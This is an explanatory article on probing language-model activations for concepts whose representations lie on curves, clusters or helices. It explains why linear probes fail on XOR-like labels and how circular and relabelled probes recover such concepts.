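# Nonlinear probes for concepts on curved representation manifolds

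## Probes, activations and curved representations

A probe is a small model trained to predict a labelled concept, such as the tense of a verb or the truth of a statement, from the numbers inside a larger neural network. If the probe succeeds on inputs it wasn't trained on, those numbers carry information about the concept. Most probes are linear, meaning they use one straight direction in the space of those numbers. Researchers use nonlinear probes because the values of some concepts lie along curves, on bent surfaces or in scattered clusters, where one straight direction may not be enough.

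### Activations and the linear probe

A language model splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and looks up a list of numbers for each token in a table. This list is the token embedding. Each layer then updates the list with information from the surrounding text, so "Monday" gets different numbers after "On" than after "Black". The list for one token at one layer is called an activation. It is a vector, or a point in a space with one axis per number in the list. This space has 768 axes in the smallest GPT-2 and 4,096 in Mistral 7B.

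To train a probe, a researcher collects inputs with known labels, runs each one through the network and saves the activation at a chosen layer and token. She fits the probe on some of the saved activations, keeping the network's weights frozen, and measures its accuracy on the rest, the held-out data. With 4,096 coordinates and 2,000 examples, even a linear probe can usually fit any labels, including random ones, so only accuracy on the held-out data shows whether it found a pattern that generalizes.

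The linear probe computes a score

s(x) = w · x + b = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b

where x is the activation, d the number of its coordinates, w a list of learned weights and b a learned constant. For a yes-or-no concept the probe answers yes when s(x) is above zero, and 1/(1 + e^(−s)) turns the score into a probability. The points with s(x) = 0 form a flat boundary at right angles to w. A concept with several values gets one w and one b per value, and the highest score wins. For a numerical concept the score is itself the prediction.

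The linear probe became the default partly because it takes little compute to fit and researchers can reuse the fitted w, adding it to an activation or removing it to see how the output changes. A weighted sum also does little computation of its own, so a high score is easier to credit to the network. Linear probes also kept working. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) lists single directions that earlier researchers had found for the truth of a statement, the state of an Othello board, latitude and longitude, and people's years of birth and death. Results like these led to the linear representation hypothesis. In its strong form, it holds that every concept lies along a one-dimensional line and that an activation is a sum of a few such concepts. Engels and colleagues dispute the claim that every concept lies along a line.

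### Curves in a high-dimensional space

A manifold is a space that looks flat near each of its points, as the Earth's surface does to someone standing on it. If the activations trace a curve or surface as a concept's value varies smoothly, that curve or surface is the concept's representation manifold. Its intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on it, and the ambient dimension is the number of coordinates of the surrounding space. A curve through the activations of Mistral 7B has intrinsic dimension 1 and ambient dimension 4,096. Curvature is the rate at which the manifold turns away from a straight line or flat plane. For a circle of radius r, it is 1/r everywhere.

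The unit circle, the set of points (cos θ, sin θ), is enough to show what curvature does to distance. The geodesic distance g between two points is the length of the shorter arc between them. The chord, the straight-line distance, is

c = 2 sin(g/2)

For neighbours among seven evenly spaced points, the distance along the circle (g, about 0.90) and the straight-line distance (c, about 0.87) are nearly equal. Opposite points are π (about 3.14) apart along the circle but only 2 apart in a straight line. The midpoint of that line is the centre of the circle, which is far from every point on the manifold.

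*The World Inside Neural Networks*, an essay by the interpretability company Goodfire, gives a small example of what can happen on such a shortcut. Goodfire trained a model to predict the next picture of a car in a valley, and the model's vectors for the car's position formed a curve. When the researchers moved a vector along the curve, the predicted car moved smoothly over the hill. When they moved it in a straight line between two positions, the pictures became garbled along the way. Some of these lines hit another part of the curve, and the car jumped to the corresponding position.

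In a language model's activations, such a curve is mixed with representations of other concepts. Text contains far more concepts than an activation has coordinates, and the superposition hypothesis (Elhage et al., 2022) is that the network adds the concepts' vectors together: x = Σᵢ fᵢvᵢ, where vᵢ is the direction of concept i and fᵢ is its strength, which is zero for most concepts on any one input. This many directions cannot all be orthogonal, but they can be nearly orthogonal, with a small dot product between any two. Engels and colleagues generalise the formula by letting fᵢ be a low-dimensional vector and replacing vᵢ with a matrix, so that a circle can occupy its own plane, though a probe for that circle still receives the whole sum x as input.

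### Circles, a helix and seven spokes

Engels and colleagues found their circles without choosing a concept beforehand. They started from sparse autoencoders, which rebuild each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. They expected a circle to be represented by many dictionary vectors that point in similar directions, so they grouped the vectors by the angles between them and rebuilt the activations from one group at a time. Then they plotted the results along their principal components, the directions in which the points vary most. They found days of the week and months of the year in order around circles in both GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. In GPT-2 they also found years of the twentieth century arranged this way.

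Two unrelated features can look like a shape when plotted against each other. Engels and colleagues therefore scored every group in GPT-2 on how hard it was to split its planes into statistically independent axes, and on how rarely its points fell near zero along some direction. Out of 1,000 groups, the three circles ranked 9th, 15th and 28th.

They also found that some models calculate with the weekday circle. Mistral 7B correctly completed 31 of 49 prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", and Llama 3 8B completed 29. For these prompts, the researchers fitted a linear map from the activation's five leading principal components to the point (cos 2πα/7, sin 2πα/7), where α is the number of the day. They then moved the activation to another day's point. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation did. (The map is linear and only its target is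 curved. The Manifold Probe uses a similar idea; see "Keeping the probe linear by changing the target".) GPT-2 also has a clear weekday circle but completed only 8 of the 49 prompts correctly, so having the circle is poor evidence that a network can calculate with it.

Numbers take a more elaborate form. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, ran the model GPT-J on the integers from 0 to 360 and applied a Fourier transform, which splits a signal into repeating waves, to the activations after the first layer. Waves with periods 2, 5 and 10 stood out. For the integers below 100, the leading principal component also rose roughly in a straight line. A line combined with circles makes a helix:

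h(a) = C [a, cos(2πa/T₁), sin(2πa/T₁), …, cos(2πa/T₄), sin(2πa/T₄)]ᵀ

Here a is the number, the periods T are 2, 5, 10 and 100, and C is a matrix fitted by linear regression. One reason for choosing the period of 100 was that people write numbers in base ten.

To test causality, they gave GPT-J a sum with the wrong first number, replaced the activation on that number with the helix's point for the right one, and measured how much the model's score for the right answer rose. At the best layer it rose by 7.21, compared with 8.34 using the real activation and 6.13 using a reconstruction from the same number of principal components. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order did not have this effect, which is evidence against the worry that nine free functions can fit anything. Results were similar for Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B. But the principal components did better than the helix on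 three of five other tasks, including integer division, so these models probably also represent numbers in some other way.

The shape that best fits a concept's representations can depend on the prompt. In *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2026) compared candidate shapes for dates and times in three models of two to three billion parameters. For each shape, they specified how far apart any two labels should be, using the chord length for a circle. They then searched for the linear projection that best reproduced those distances and measured the misfit on held-out activations. Dates fitted a circle best in all three models when the prompt was about who did something first, but the same dates fitted clusters best when it was about the season. Scores for rival shapes were often close, so they added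 significance tests.

The weekday circle has since proved less continuous than it looks. Engels and colleagues had noticed that "very early on Monday" sits a little towards Sunday in Mistral 7B, and took this as a sign that the circle represents continuous time. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether positions between the days carry meaning, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B. They averaged the activations for each weekday and fitted a smooth closed curve through the seven averages. Adding a clock time to the sentence moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees around this ring, where neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart, and phrases like "very rainy" moved it about as far. Pushing the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. A push of the same size off the ring, in the direction that separates "late"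 from "early", changed it by one to two hours.

Gupta and colleagues also moved the activation around the ring in equal steps at an early layer. The later layers responded little near each weekday and sharply between weekdays, as one would expect of seven separate states. Gupta and colleagues do not call the circular arrangement spurious, and they are careful about the sensitivity result because it is not settled whether a weak response reliably marks where natural activations lie. Weekdays are also a discrete concept, so colour might behave differently.

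In their measurements on web text, activations for the same weekday scattered by 0.65 of the ring's radius, not much less than the spacing of 0.90 between neighbouring days. Most of this scatter came from the preceding words, which shifted all seven days together. Removing the shared shift reduced it to 0.23. A weekday probe for this model therefore has to separate seven blurred clusters, and there would be little between them for a probe to detect.

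### One smooth manifold, or many pieces

Particular concepts can lie on local curves without all of a model's vectors lying on one smooth surface. Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025), in *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*, tested the larger claim on the token embeddings of GPT-2, Llemma 7B, Mistral 7B and Pythia 6.9B. They counted the other tokens within a distance r of each token. On a gently curved manifold of dimension n, the count grows like rⁿ, so a plot of the logarithm of the count against the logarithm of r is a straight line of slope n. A statistically significant break in the slope is evidence against a manifold at that token. If the slope rises at the break, it is also evidence against a fiber bundle, a looser structure whose apparent dimension may fall as r grows.

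Breaks were rare. The manifold hypothesis failed at 68 of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens, 33 of Llemma's 32,016, 40 of Mistral's 32,016 and 54 of Pythia's 50,254, which is about one token in a thousand. One true break is enough to refute a smooth manifold through every token. A very sharp bend can produce the same pattern, though, and Robinson and colleagues say that their test cannot tell a bend from a break. (Nor does a token that passes thereby count as evidence for a manifold.)

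The estimated dimensions are broader evidence, because a connected manifold has the same dimension everywhere. At small distances, the estimates for the middle half of Mistral's tokens ranged from 9 to 220. These estimates are rough. For Llemma, all three quartiles were 4,096, the full dimension of the space, which is hard to take literally with only 32,016 points.

Token embeddings are only the input to the network, and most probes read later layers. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) reports low intrinsic dimension from the first layer onwards and concludes that the layers organise activations onto a low-dimensional manifold. But activations that lie on several separate pieces could also give a low estimate. Robinson and colleagues prove that longer contexts do not permanently remove the irregularities in token embeddings, but their proof covers sequences of embeddings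 before any layer has processed them.

A stratified space consists of manifolds of different dimensions joined together, like a sheet of paper with a thread glued to its edge. Li and Sarwate (2025), in *Unraveling the Localized Latents*, looked for one in last-layer activations from 3,000 reviews, tweets and news articles. They trained a mixture of experts, a model that sends each activation to one or more of several simple sub-models, and sorted the activations into five groups. Then they counted how many principal components it took to cover 75% of the variance in each group. The counts ranged from 2 to 16 for Llama-3.2-1B and from 5 to 15 for RoBERTa. The groups differ, but Li and Sarwate fixed the number of groups in advance, so the method could not have found that the activations form a single piece. Counting principal components also overstates the dimension of anything curved. A circle,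 for example, has intrinsic dimension 1 but needs two components.

In *Beyond Linear Concepts*, Specht, Krey and colleagues (2026) found evidence for clusters by searching for dense regions among 100,000 token activations per layer in GPT-2, Llama and Qwen models. In the median case, 45% of tokens fell into a cluster, with a higher share in early layers than in late ones, and the algorithm marked the rest as noise. They ran the clustering on activations compressed with UMAP, which, as Robinson and colleagues point out, fits a smooth structure to data whether or not the data have one. None of this work settles the global shape. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) makes the weaker assumption that a smooth manifold approximates the data within each small neighbourhood, which is about as much as a probe's designer can safely assume.

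### What a probing result is meant to answer

Researchers usually fit a probe to find out whether a network encodes a concept at some layer. But they measure only how well one family of probes, trained on a certain amount of data, predicts the labels from the activations. A linear probe can miss a concept that the network encodes. In the plane of the weekday circle, for example, no straight line separates Monday and Thursday from the other five days, although each day has a distinct position.

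An expressive probe can compute something that the network did not. Suppose an activation contains the helices for 34 and 58 but no information about their sum. A large enough probe could learn to add the two numbers and output 92. It would also be accurate on held-out data, because addition works on new examples too. Increasing the capacity of a family of probes, which is the range of labellings it can fit, makes the probes less likely to miss information that is in the activation but more likely to produce this kind of false success. Control tasks, which train the probe on random labels, are one way to measure how much a probe can do by itself (see "Control tasks and selectivity").

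## What a linear probe can and cannot read from curves and clusters

Whether a linear probe can read a concept depends on where the labels fall on the representation's shape, so a probe can read some concepts perfectly from a curved representation and fail on a flat one. Small examples without noise show this most clearly, because only the geometry can make the probe fail.

### Bending a line into a parabola

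Suppose a network encodes temperature along a straight line, with t running from −1 (freezing) to 1 (boiling), and the concept "mild" covers t between −1/2 and 1/2. A linear probe's score wt + b crosses zero at most once, so the probe can exclude one end of the line but not both. If all temperatures are equally common, its best possible accuracy is 75%, which it reaches by classifying everything below t = 1/2 as mild.

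Now bend the line into a parabola, so that the activation is (t, t²). The probe with w = (0, −1) and b = 1/4 has the score

s = 1/4 − t²

which is positive exactly when the temperature is mild. The horizontal line at height 1/4 separates the bottom of the parabola from both of its arms. The probe is still linear, and it now makes no errors.

The linear score at an average of several points, weighted or not, is the same average of their scores. If every yes point has a positive score and every no point a negative one, the same is therefore true of their averages. A linear probe must fail if some average of yes points coincides with some average of no points. For a finite set of points, if no such averages coincide, some linear probe gets every point right. On the straight line, the mild point t = 0 is the midpoint of the two extremes, so no linear probe can separate it from them. On the parabola,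 every average of the extremes has height 1, including their midpoint (0, 1), while the mild point is at (0, 0), so a linear probe can separate them.

A linear probe can separate more labelings of a curve when the curve bends through more dimensions. If the activation is (t, t², …, tᵖ), the probe can compute any polynomial in t of degree up to p, which can change sign up to p times. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) suggests, as a working hypothesis, that networks bend their representations for this reason. Each layer feeds the next in large part through linear maps, and those maps can compute more functions from a curve that spans more dimensions.

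In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) attribute the curves to statistics of the text instead. How often two months appear together depends only on the time between them, and the paper proves that this kind of symmetry governs the shapes in word-embedding models. The two explanations are compatible, and a linear probe benefits from the curvature under either one. In *Neural Manifold Geometry Encodes Feature Fields*, Yocum, Allen and colleagues (2026) prove more generally that the geometry of the embedding fully determines which functions are linearly readable.

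### Arcs on a circle

At the point (cos θ, sin θ) of the unit circle, the linear score is

s(θ) = w₁ cos θ + w₂ sin θ + b = R cos(θ − φ) + b

where R is the length of w and φ is its angle. This is a single wave around the circle, raised or lowered by b, so it is positive on at most one arc, centred on φ. To pick out an arc that extends an angle h to either side of φ, set R = 1 and b = −cos h. A linear probe can therefore read any single arc, such as January to March on a circle of months.

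A set of linear probes can cover a whole curve. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) describes activations that trace a curved surface as a model's belief about a bell-shaped distribution changes. The researchers fitted linear probes for nine values of the distribution's mean, from 300 to 700 in steps of 50, and found that together the probes represented the surface well.

A linear probe cannot separate two opposite arcs of a circle from the rest of it. Suppose June is at 0° and December at 180°, and the concept is "near a solstice", meaning within 30° of either. A linear probe's score at the centre of the circle is the average of its scores at 0° and 180°, and also the average of its scores at 90° and 270°. A correct probe would need the first average to be positive and the second negative, which is impossible because they are equal. A polynomial of degree 2 can separate the arcs, because cos²θ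 − 3/4 is positive on exactly these two arcs.

In general, a polynomial score needs degree at least k to pick out k separate arcs of a circle. On the unit circle, the two coordinates are cos θ and sin θ. If z = e^(iθ), then cos θ = (z + 1/z)/2 and sin θ = (z − 1/z)/(2i), so a polynomial of degree m in the coordinates becomes a sum of powers of z from z⁻ᵐ to zᵐ. Multiplying by zᵐ, which is never zero on the circle, gives an ordinary polynomial in z of degree at most 2m. Unless this polynomial is zero everywhere, it has at most 2m zeros, so the score changes sign at most 2m times around the circle. The score must change sign at both ends of each arc, which is 2k times in total, so m must be at least k.

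Degree k is also enough. Each arc has a linear score that is positive on that arc alone, and the product of these k scores is a polynomial of degree k. On any arc, one factor is positive and the other k − 1 are negative. Outside the arcs, all k factors are negative, so the product has one sign on the arcs and the opposite sign everywhere else. Lee and Kondor (2026) checked the rule for two to eight arcs in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* and found that a probe one degree too low could not fit even its training points (see "Kernel and polynomial probes").

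The rule applies to a flat circle, but real rings are often not flat. Modell and colleagues plotted the weekday and month rings of Mistral 7B in three dimensions and found that they rise and fall along the third principal component, which the usual two-dimensional plots hide. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) calls such saddle-shaped rings "Pringles" and derives both circles and Pringles from cyclic symmetry in the statistics of text. A simple Pringle is (cos θ, sin θ, a cos 2θ), where a is the height of the saddle. The plane at height a/2 separates the two arcs near the solstices from the rest of the ring, so a linear probe on all three coordinates can read them.

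A linear probe might be able to separate even numbers from odd ones on GPT-J's number helix, even though they alternate at every step along it. Kantamneni and Tegmark's formula for the helix includes a wave of period 2, cos(πa), which is 1 for even numbers a and −1 for odd ones. If this wave has its own direction in the activation, one weighted sum separates the two groups.

### Seven clusters in two dimensions and in six

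The seven weekday clusters that Gupta and colleagues found are a useful test case. If clusters are tight, what a linear probe can read from them depends on the positions of their centres. The centres are affinely independent if none lies in the flat space through the others. For example, three points are affinely independent if they do not all lie on one line, and four if they do not all lie on one plane.

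A linear probe can give affinely independent centres any labels at all. Let the centres be c₁, …, cₙ in d dimensions, and choose a target yᵢ for each one, 1 for yes and −1 for no. The probe has to satisfy

w · cᵢ + b = yᵢ for every i

These are n linear equations in d + 1 unknowns. Affine independence means that the extended vectors (cᵢ, 1) are linearly independent, so a solution exists for every choice of targets. If each activation lies within a distance ρ of its centre, its score differs from the centre's score by at most ρ times the length of w. The probe is right on every activation if this product is below 1. The clusters also have to be well separated, because centres that are almost affinely dependent can require a very long w.

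At most d + 1 points can be affinely independent in d dimensions, so the cluster centres for the seven days of the week need at least six dimensions to be affinely independent. If they are, a linear probe can read any of the 2⁷ = 128 ways of dividing the week into yes and no days.

When the days of the week lie on a circle in a plane, a linear probe can pick out only unbroken runs of days. It can pick out the weekend, for example, but not Monday and Thursday together. There are 42 such runs (seven starting days times six lengths). Counting the all-yes and all-no labellings, a linear probe can read 44 in total. A degree-2 polynomial probe can read another 70, those with two separate runs, and a degree-3 probe can read the last 14, such as Monday, Wednesday and Friday.

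Even in the plane, a linear probe with one score per day can classify all seven days correctly, because each day occupies its own arc. A researcher could then group the probe's predictions to determine whether the day is either Monday or Thursday. This does not contradict the count of 44, because choosing the highest of the seven scores is a nonlinear step.

A probe usually receives the full activation, so a labelling that looks linearly inseparable in a two-dimensional plot may still be linearly readable. Whether it is depends on how far the seven centres extend outside the plane relative to how much the activations scatter around them.

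### XOR and directions that reverse

Four clusters can defeat a linear probe in any number of dimensions. Suppose one feature, a, is 1 if the subject of a sentence is plural and −1 if it is singular, and another feature, b, records the same for the verb. The concept is a grammatical error, meaning that a and b differ. Logicians call this function XOR, or "exclusive or". If the network encodes each feature along a direction of its own, the activation is

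x = c + au + bv

where c is a constant vector and u and v are the two directions. The four possible activations are then the corners of a parallelogram. The two yes corners are at opposite ends of one diagonal, the two no corners are at opposite ends of the other, and the diagonals cross at their midpoints. The average of the yes corners is therefore the average of the no corners, and no linear probe gets all four right.

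A linear probe could classify three of the four corners correctly, but ordinary training on balanced data usually does worse because the corners pull w in directions that cancel. Lee and Kondor placed such a parallelogram at random in 64 dimensions, and their linear probe stayed at chance while a quadratic probe reached perfect accuracy. The extra dimensions did not help the linear probe because the four corners still lay in one plane. The quadratic probe only needed the product −ab, which is positive exactly when the features a and b differ.

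A concept whose direction reverses from one cluster to the next leads to the same problem. For example, a network might separate book reviews from film reviews along one direction and favourable from unfavourable reviews along another, with favourable reviews on the positive side for books but on the negative side for films. Let g be 1 for books and −1 for films, and let p be 1 or −1 for the side. A review is favourable when g and p are equal, which is XOR with the labels swapped. The four groups are again the corners of a parallelogram with matching labels at opposite corners. Separate linear probes for books and films would both classify perfectly, but their weights along the second direction would have opposite signs. Local probes use this structure (see "Local probes for clustered activations").

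Gupta and colleagues' weekday experiments may contain a real case. They gave the model prompts such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves" and varied how strongly the prompt favoured one day. As the odds became more even, the activations moved from one day's position straight towards the centre of the ring, rather than around the ring towards the other day. For pairs of weekdays two days apart, the mean distance from the centre fell from 0.56 to 0.43 of the ring's radius.

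In this plane, greater certainty moves the activation further from the centre, in a different direction for each day. If all seven days are equally common and evenly spaced, the certain and uncertain activations both average to the centre, so a linear probe restricted to the plane cannot separate them. The squared distance from the centre at least has a different average for each group. Certainty may also have a single direction outside the plane, which a linear probe on all the coordinates could use.

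A network can remove the difficulty by computing the XOR itself. If it adds the product ab along a third direction, the four corners no longer lie in a plane, so a linear probe can read any labels from them. *Compressed Computation* (2025) discusses Marks's observation that such XOR directions are common in models, and a problem they cause. A probe for one binary feature trained only on inputs where a second is off cannot distinguish the first feature from the XOR of both, because the two are identical on those inputs. They have opposite values when the second feature is on.

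In the toy network that *Compressed Computation* analyses, reading the XOR required coefficients of 20/3 to 40/3, while reading the plain feature required 8/3 to 4. Most probe training penalises large weights, so it would tend to favour the plain feature. This may be why probes still generalise fairly well despite the XOR directions.

### Three causes of failure

A linear probe can do badly for reasons other than a curved representation. *Probing the Probes* (Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke, 2025) notes that the network may not have learned the concept, or may encode it nonlinearly. Nonlinear encoding covers two distinct situations, and a shortage of data or signal can look like either.

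When a concept's values lie along a curve, there may be no flat boundary that separates the values where the answer is yes from those where it is no. For example, if the months lie on a flat circle, June and December are on opposite sides, so no straight line separates the months near a solstice from the rest.

In the grammar example, by contrast, the network encodes each feature along a straight line, and the label is a nonlinear function of the two features. Lee and Kondor built several cases of this kind by giving two small Pythia models sentences such as "A is true. B is false. C is true." Linear probes read each of the three truth values perfectly at every layer tested. A weighted sum of those probes' scores was enough for "A and B" and for the majority of the three values. XOR of two values needed a polynomial of degree 2, and parity (whether the number of true statements is odd) needed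 degree 3. The required degree was the same at every tested layer of both models, as expected if it came from the label rather than from the shape of the activations.

The third cause is too little data or signal. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (Hai and Li, 2026) describes a researcher who probes a model for information about gender. Her probe has an AUC of 1.0 on pairs such as "He is a doctor" and "She is a doctor". (AUC is the probability that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance.) The same probe on the same model has an AUC of 0.70 on a realistic set of texts, where about seven in ten sentences mention no demographic attribute, and 0.55 on a hundred sentences with even fewer such mentions, which she cannot distinguish from chance.

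Hai and Li assume two bell-shaped clusters with equal spread and uninformative texts halfway between them. If a fraction α of the texts carries the signal, the highest possible AUC is

AUC = α² Φ(s/√2) + 2α(1 − α) Φ(s/(2√2)) + (1 − α)²/2

where s is the distance between the clusters in units of their spread, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The three terms are for pairs in which both texts carry the signal, one does, or neither does. If neither does, the ranking is a coin toss. Even when the clusters are so far apart that both values of Φ are practically 1, α = 0.3 allows an AUC of at most 0.755. This limit also applies to kernel and MLP probes, because no probe can recover a signal that the input does not contain.

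The number of examples also limits what a probe can detect. Hai and Li calculate α, the smallest fraction of texts that must carry the signal for a test to reliably distinguish a probe's AUC from chance. With a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detection, α is about 5.1/(s√n), where n is the number of examples and s is the distance between clusters, measured in spreads. For clusters one spread apart, 100 examples are enough only if about half of the texts carry the signal, and 400 are enough if a quarter do. Below the threshold, they recommend reporting the test as "underpowered" rather than the model as "unbiased".

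The causes lead to different predictions:

| Cause | Linear probe with more data | Nonlinear probe | What else to expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curved representation | Still fails | Succeeds | The average activations for successive values trace a bend, and a linear probe works on a short stretch with one boundary |
| Nonlinear label on straight features | Still fails | Succeeds | Linear probes read each feature separately, and the group averages form a parallelogram |
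| Too few examples | Improves | Often does worse, since it has more to fit | Training accuracy is far above held-out accuracy |
| Too little signal | Levels off below perfect | Meets the same limit | Accuracy is high on the inputs that carry the signal |

The nonlinear probe succeeds in both of the first two rows, so its success doesn't distinguish between them. The gap between linear and nonlinear probes doesn't show whether a representation is curved either. XOR produces the largest possible gap, from chance to perfect, even when both features are encoded in straight lines, while the parabola is curved and produces no gap for "mild". *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) nevertheless treats a large gap as a sign of nonlinear representations, and *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) interprets a large gap at a layer as nonlinear encoding there.

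*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* also describes its gap as information that is present but not yet aligned with the model's output. A concept that is not aligned with the output can still lie along a straight direction.

A curved representation is not always clearly distinct from a nonlinear label. For example, "near a solstice" is a nonlinear function of cos θ and sin θ, and a linear probe can read both. The useful distinction is between one concept whose values lie along a curve and several independent features that combine. The group averages in the table can help to tell these apart.

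### More dimensions than examples

A linear probe can fit its training data even when the concept is not linearly encoded. As with the seven weekdays in six dimensions, n individual examples are typically affinely independent when the activation has at least n − 1 coordinates, so a linear probe can fit any labels assigned to them, even those of XOR. With fifty XOR training examples in 64 dimensions, each with a little random variation, the probe can use that variation to get every training label right and still be at chance on new examples.

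Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues trained linear probes on ResNet50, an image-recognition network, for 148 kinds of object, such as buildings, dogs and cars. Each probe's training set had 50 images with the object and 50 without. The training images were perfectly separable for all 148 concepts, but the probes averaged 81% accuracy on held-out images, compared with 50% for guessing.

When a linear probe separates the training data perfectly, its weights are also poorly determined. Many boundaries fit the data, and without a penalty on large weights, the training loss keeps falling as the weight vector w grows longer. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found that the resulting direction depended on the optimisation algorithm, so they did not treat it as the network's true direction for the concept.

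Held-out accuracy can also mislead if something else in the images correlates with the object. For each concept, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues collected images without the object that an ordinary probe had wrongly accepted. They then trained a second probe to tell these mistakes from other images without the object. Although the second probe was trained without any examples of its concept, it detected the concept in held-out images with an average accuracy of 74%, only seven points below the ordinary probe.

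## Keeping the probe linear by changing the target

A linear probe can predict some sets of labels but not others from the same activations. When a linear probe fails, the easiest fix is therefore to change what it predicts, which keeps the advantages of a linear probe.

### Black and white, or mine and yours

The best-known case comes from Othello, a game on an 8 × 8 board. Two players take turns placing black and white discs, and each move flips any of the opponent's discs that it traps in a line. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. It has eight layers and 512 coordinates per activation. The training data contained only lists of moves, such as "E3", without the board or the rules, yet the network's top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time. The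 network had not simply memorised games, since the error rate rose only to 0.02% when the researchers left out of training every game that began with one of the four possible opening moves.

Li and colleagues then trained probes to predict whether each tile was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong on at least 20.4% of tiles at every layer, not much better than the 26.7% error on a network with random weights. An MLP probe with one hidden layer reduced the error to 1.7%. On the random network, the MLP probe was still wrong on at least 25.4% of tiles, so it could not decode the board from just any record of the moves. Li and colleagues concluded that Othello-GPT represents the board nonlinearly.

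In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) used the same network but changed the labels. Their linear probe predicted whether a disc belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), instead of whether it was black or white. Its error fell to 0.4%, lower than the MLP probe's.

| Probe | Labels | Lowest error, Li and colleagues | Lowest error, Nanda and colleagues |
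|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | black, white, empty | 20.4% | 25.0% |
| MLP | black, white, empty | 1.7% | 1.3% |
| Linear | mine, yours, empty | not tested | 0.4% |

The reason is the XOR pattern from the previous section. Let q be 1 if the disc is mine and −1 if it is yours, and let t be 1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. The disc's colour is then

c = q · t

with 1 for black and −1 for white. On black's turns, black discs lie on the positive side of the "mine" direction, and on white's turns they lie on the negative side. As with the book and film reviews, no single set of weights fits both.

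The original error rates fit this explanation. Discs occupy about 47% of the tiles in Li and colleagues' data, so a probe that identified every empty tile but guessed the colour of every disc would be wrong about 23.5% of the time. Their linear probes were wrong 20.4% to 23.1% of the time, so they apparently detected little beyond whether a tile was empty.

The mine/yours labels also suit the network's task, because the legal moves depend on which discs belong to the player about to move. If the colours and the turn are both swapped, the legal moves stay the same, so a network that represents discs as mine and yours needs only one set of rules. Nanda and colleagues found attention heads (the parts of a transformer that bring in information from earlier tokens) that attended only to the current player's moves, and others only to the opponent's. Adding the linear probe's directions to the activations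 changed the predicted moves about as reliably as editing the activations through the MLP probe (see "Testing whether the model uses what the probe reads"). *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports nearly the same accuracies for the mine/yours labels, from 90.8% in the first layer to 99.5% in the last, and reports that a linear probe worked even on a single-layer Othello-GPT.

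The MLP probe's result still holds, since the colour was in the activations and a hidden layer is enough to multiply q by t. But the probe probably did the multiplication, so its success was poor evidence that the network's own representation was nonlinear.

Whether a representation counts as linear can therefore depend on how the researcher describes the concept. Nanda and colleagues illustrate this with gravity, which depends on the square of the distance between two objects. If a network that calculates gravitational forces has a neuron whose activation equals the squared distance, the network represents distance nonlinearly and squared distance linearly. The squared distance may be the more natural quantity for this calculation.

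### Circular probes

For a cyclic concept, such as the last digit of a number, the remedy is to predict a point on a circle. Suppose a network places the digits 0 to 9 evenly around a circle in that order. A linear probe that predicts the digit itself does badly even without noise. Its score is a single wave around the circle, so it takes most of its values twice. The best-fitting wave predicts 5.5 for both 5 and 9, and 3.5 for both 0 and 4. Its R², the share of the variance in the target that the predictions account for, is about 0.63. (An R² of 1 is perfect, and always predicting the mean gives 0.)

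A circular probe uses two linear scores, one for the sine and one for the cosine:

s₁(x) ≈ sin(2πa/T) and s₂(x) ≈ cos(2πa/T)

where a is the number and T the period, which is 10 for the last digit. Both scores are exact on the circle above. The researcher calculates the angle θ from them and converts it to a digit with θ · 10/2π. This last step is nonlinear, but it has no learned weights, so the probe cannot use it to learn the task.

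*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) fitted such pairs of probes to a Llama model's activations on sums like "34+58=", with the sum as the target. It tried every period from 1 to 150 and found clear signals at 2, 5, 10 and 20, with a strong but more diffuse signal at longer periods. Trying many periods is an easy way to find a cycle whose length isn't known. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) instead treats each coordinate of the activation as a sine wave in the number and learns the frequency, phase and amplitude of the waves. This probe decoded numbers in ordinary sentences in six language models from three families, and it was not systematically worse than the alternatives in any of them.

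Separate circular probes for each digit can together recover a full number. *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (2024) used them to reconstruct every number in the validation set from the best layer of Mistral 7B. Accuracy was much lower in the first three layers, before the network had combined much information from the context. The probes for Llama 3 8B also partly transferred to the words "zero" to "fifty", which were not in their training data. This suggests that the probes detect more than a quirk of how the model represents written digits.

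A circular probe also tests a more specific hypothesis than an ordinary classifier. A linear classifier with one weight vector per digit can separate ten clusters in up to nine dimensions, however they are arranged. The circular probe uses only two dimensions, so it fails if the digits are not in order around a circle, even when their clusters are easy to separate. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) compares both kinds of probe with an MLP probe that has 512 hidden units.

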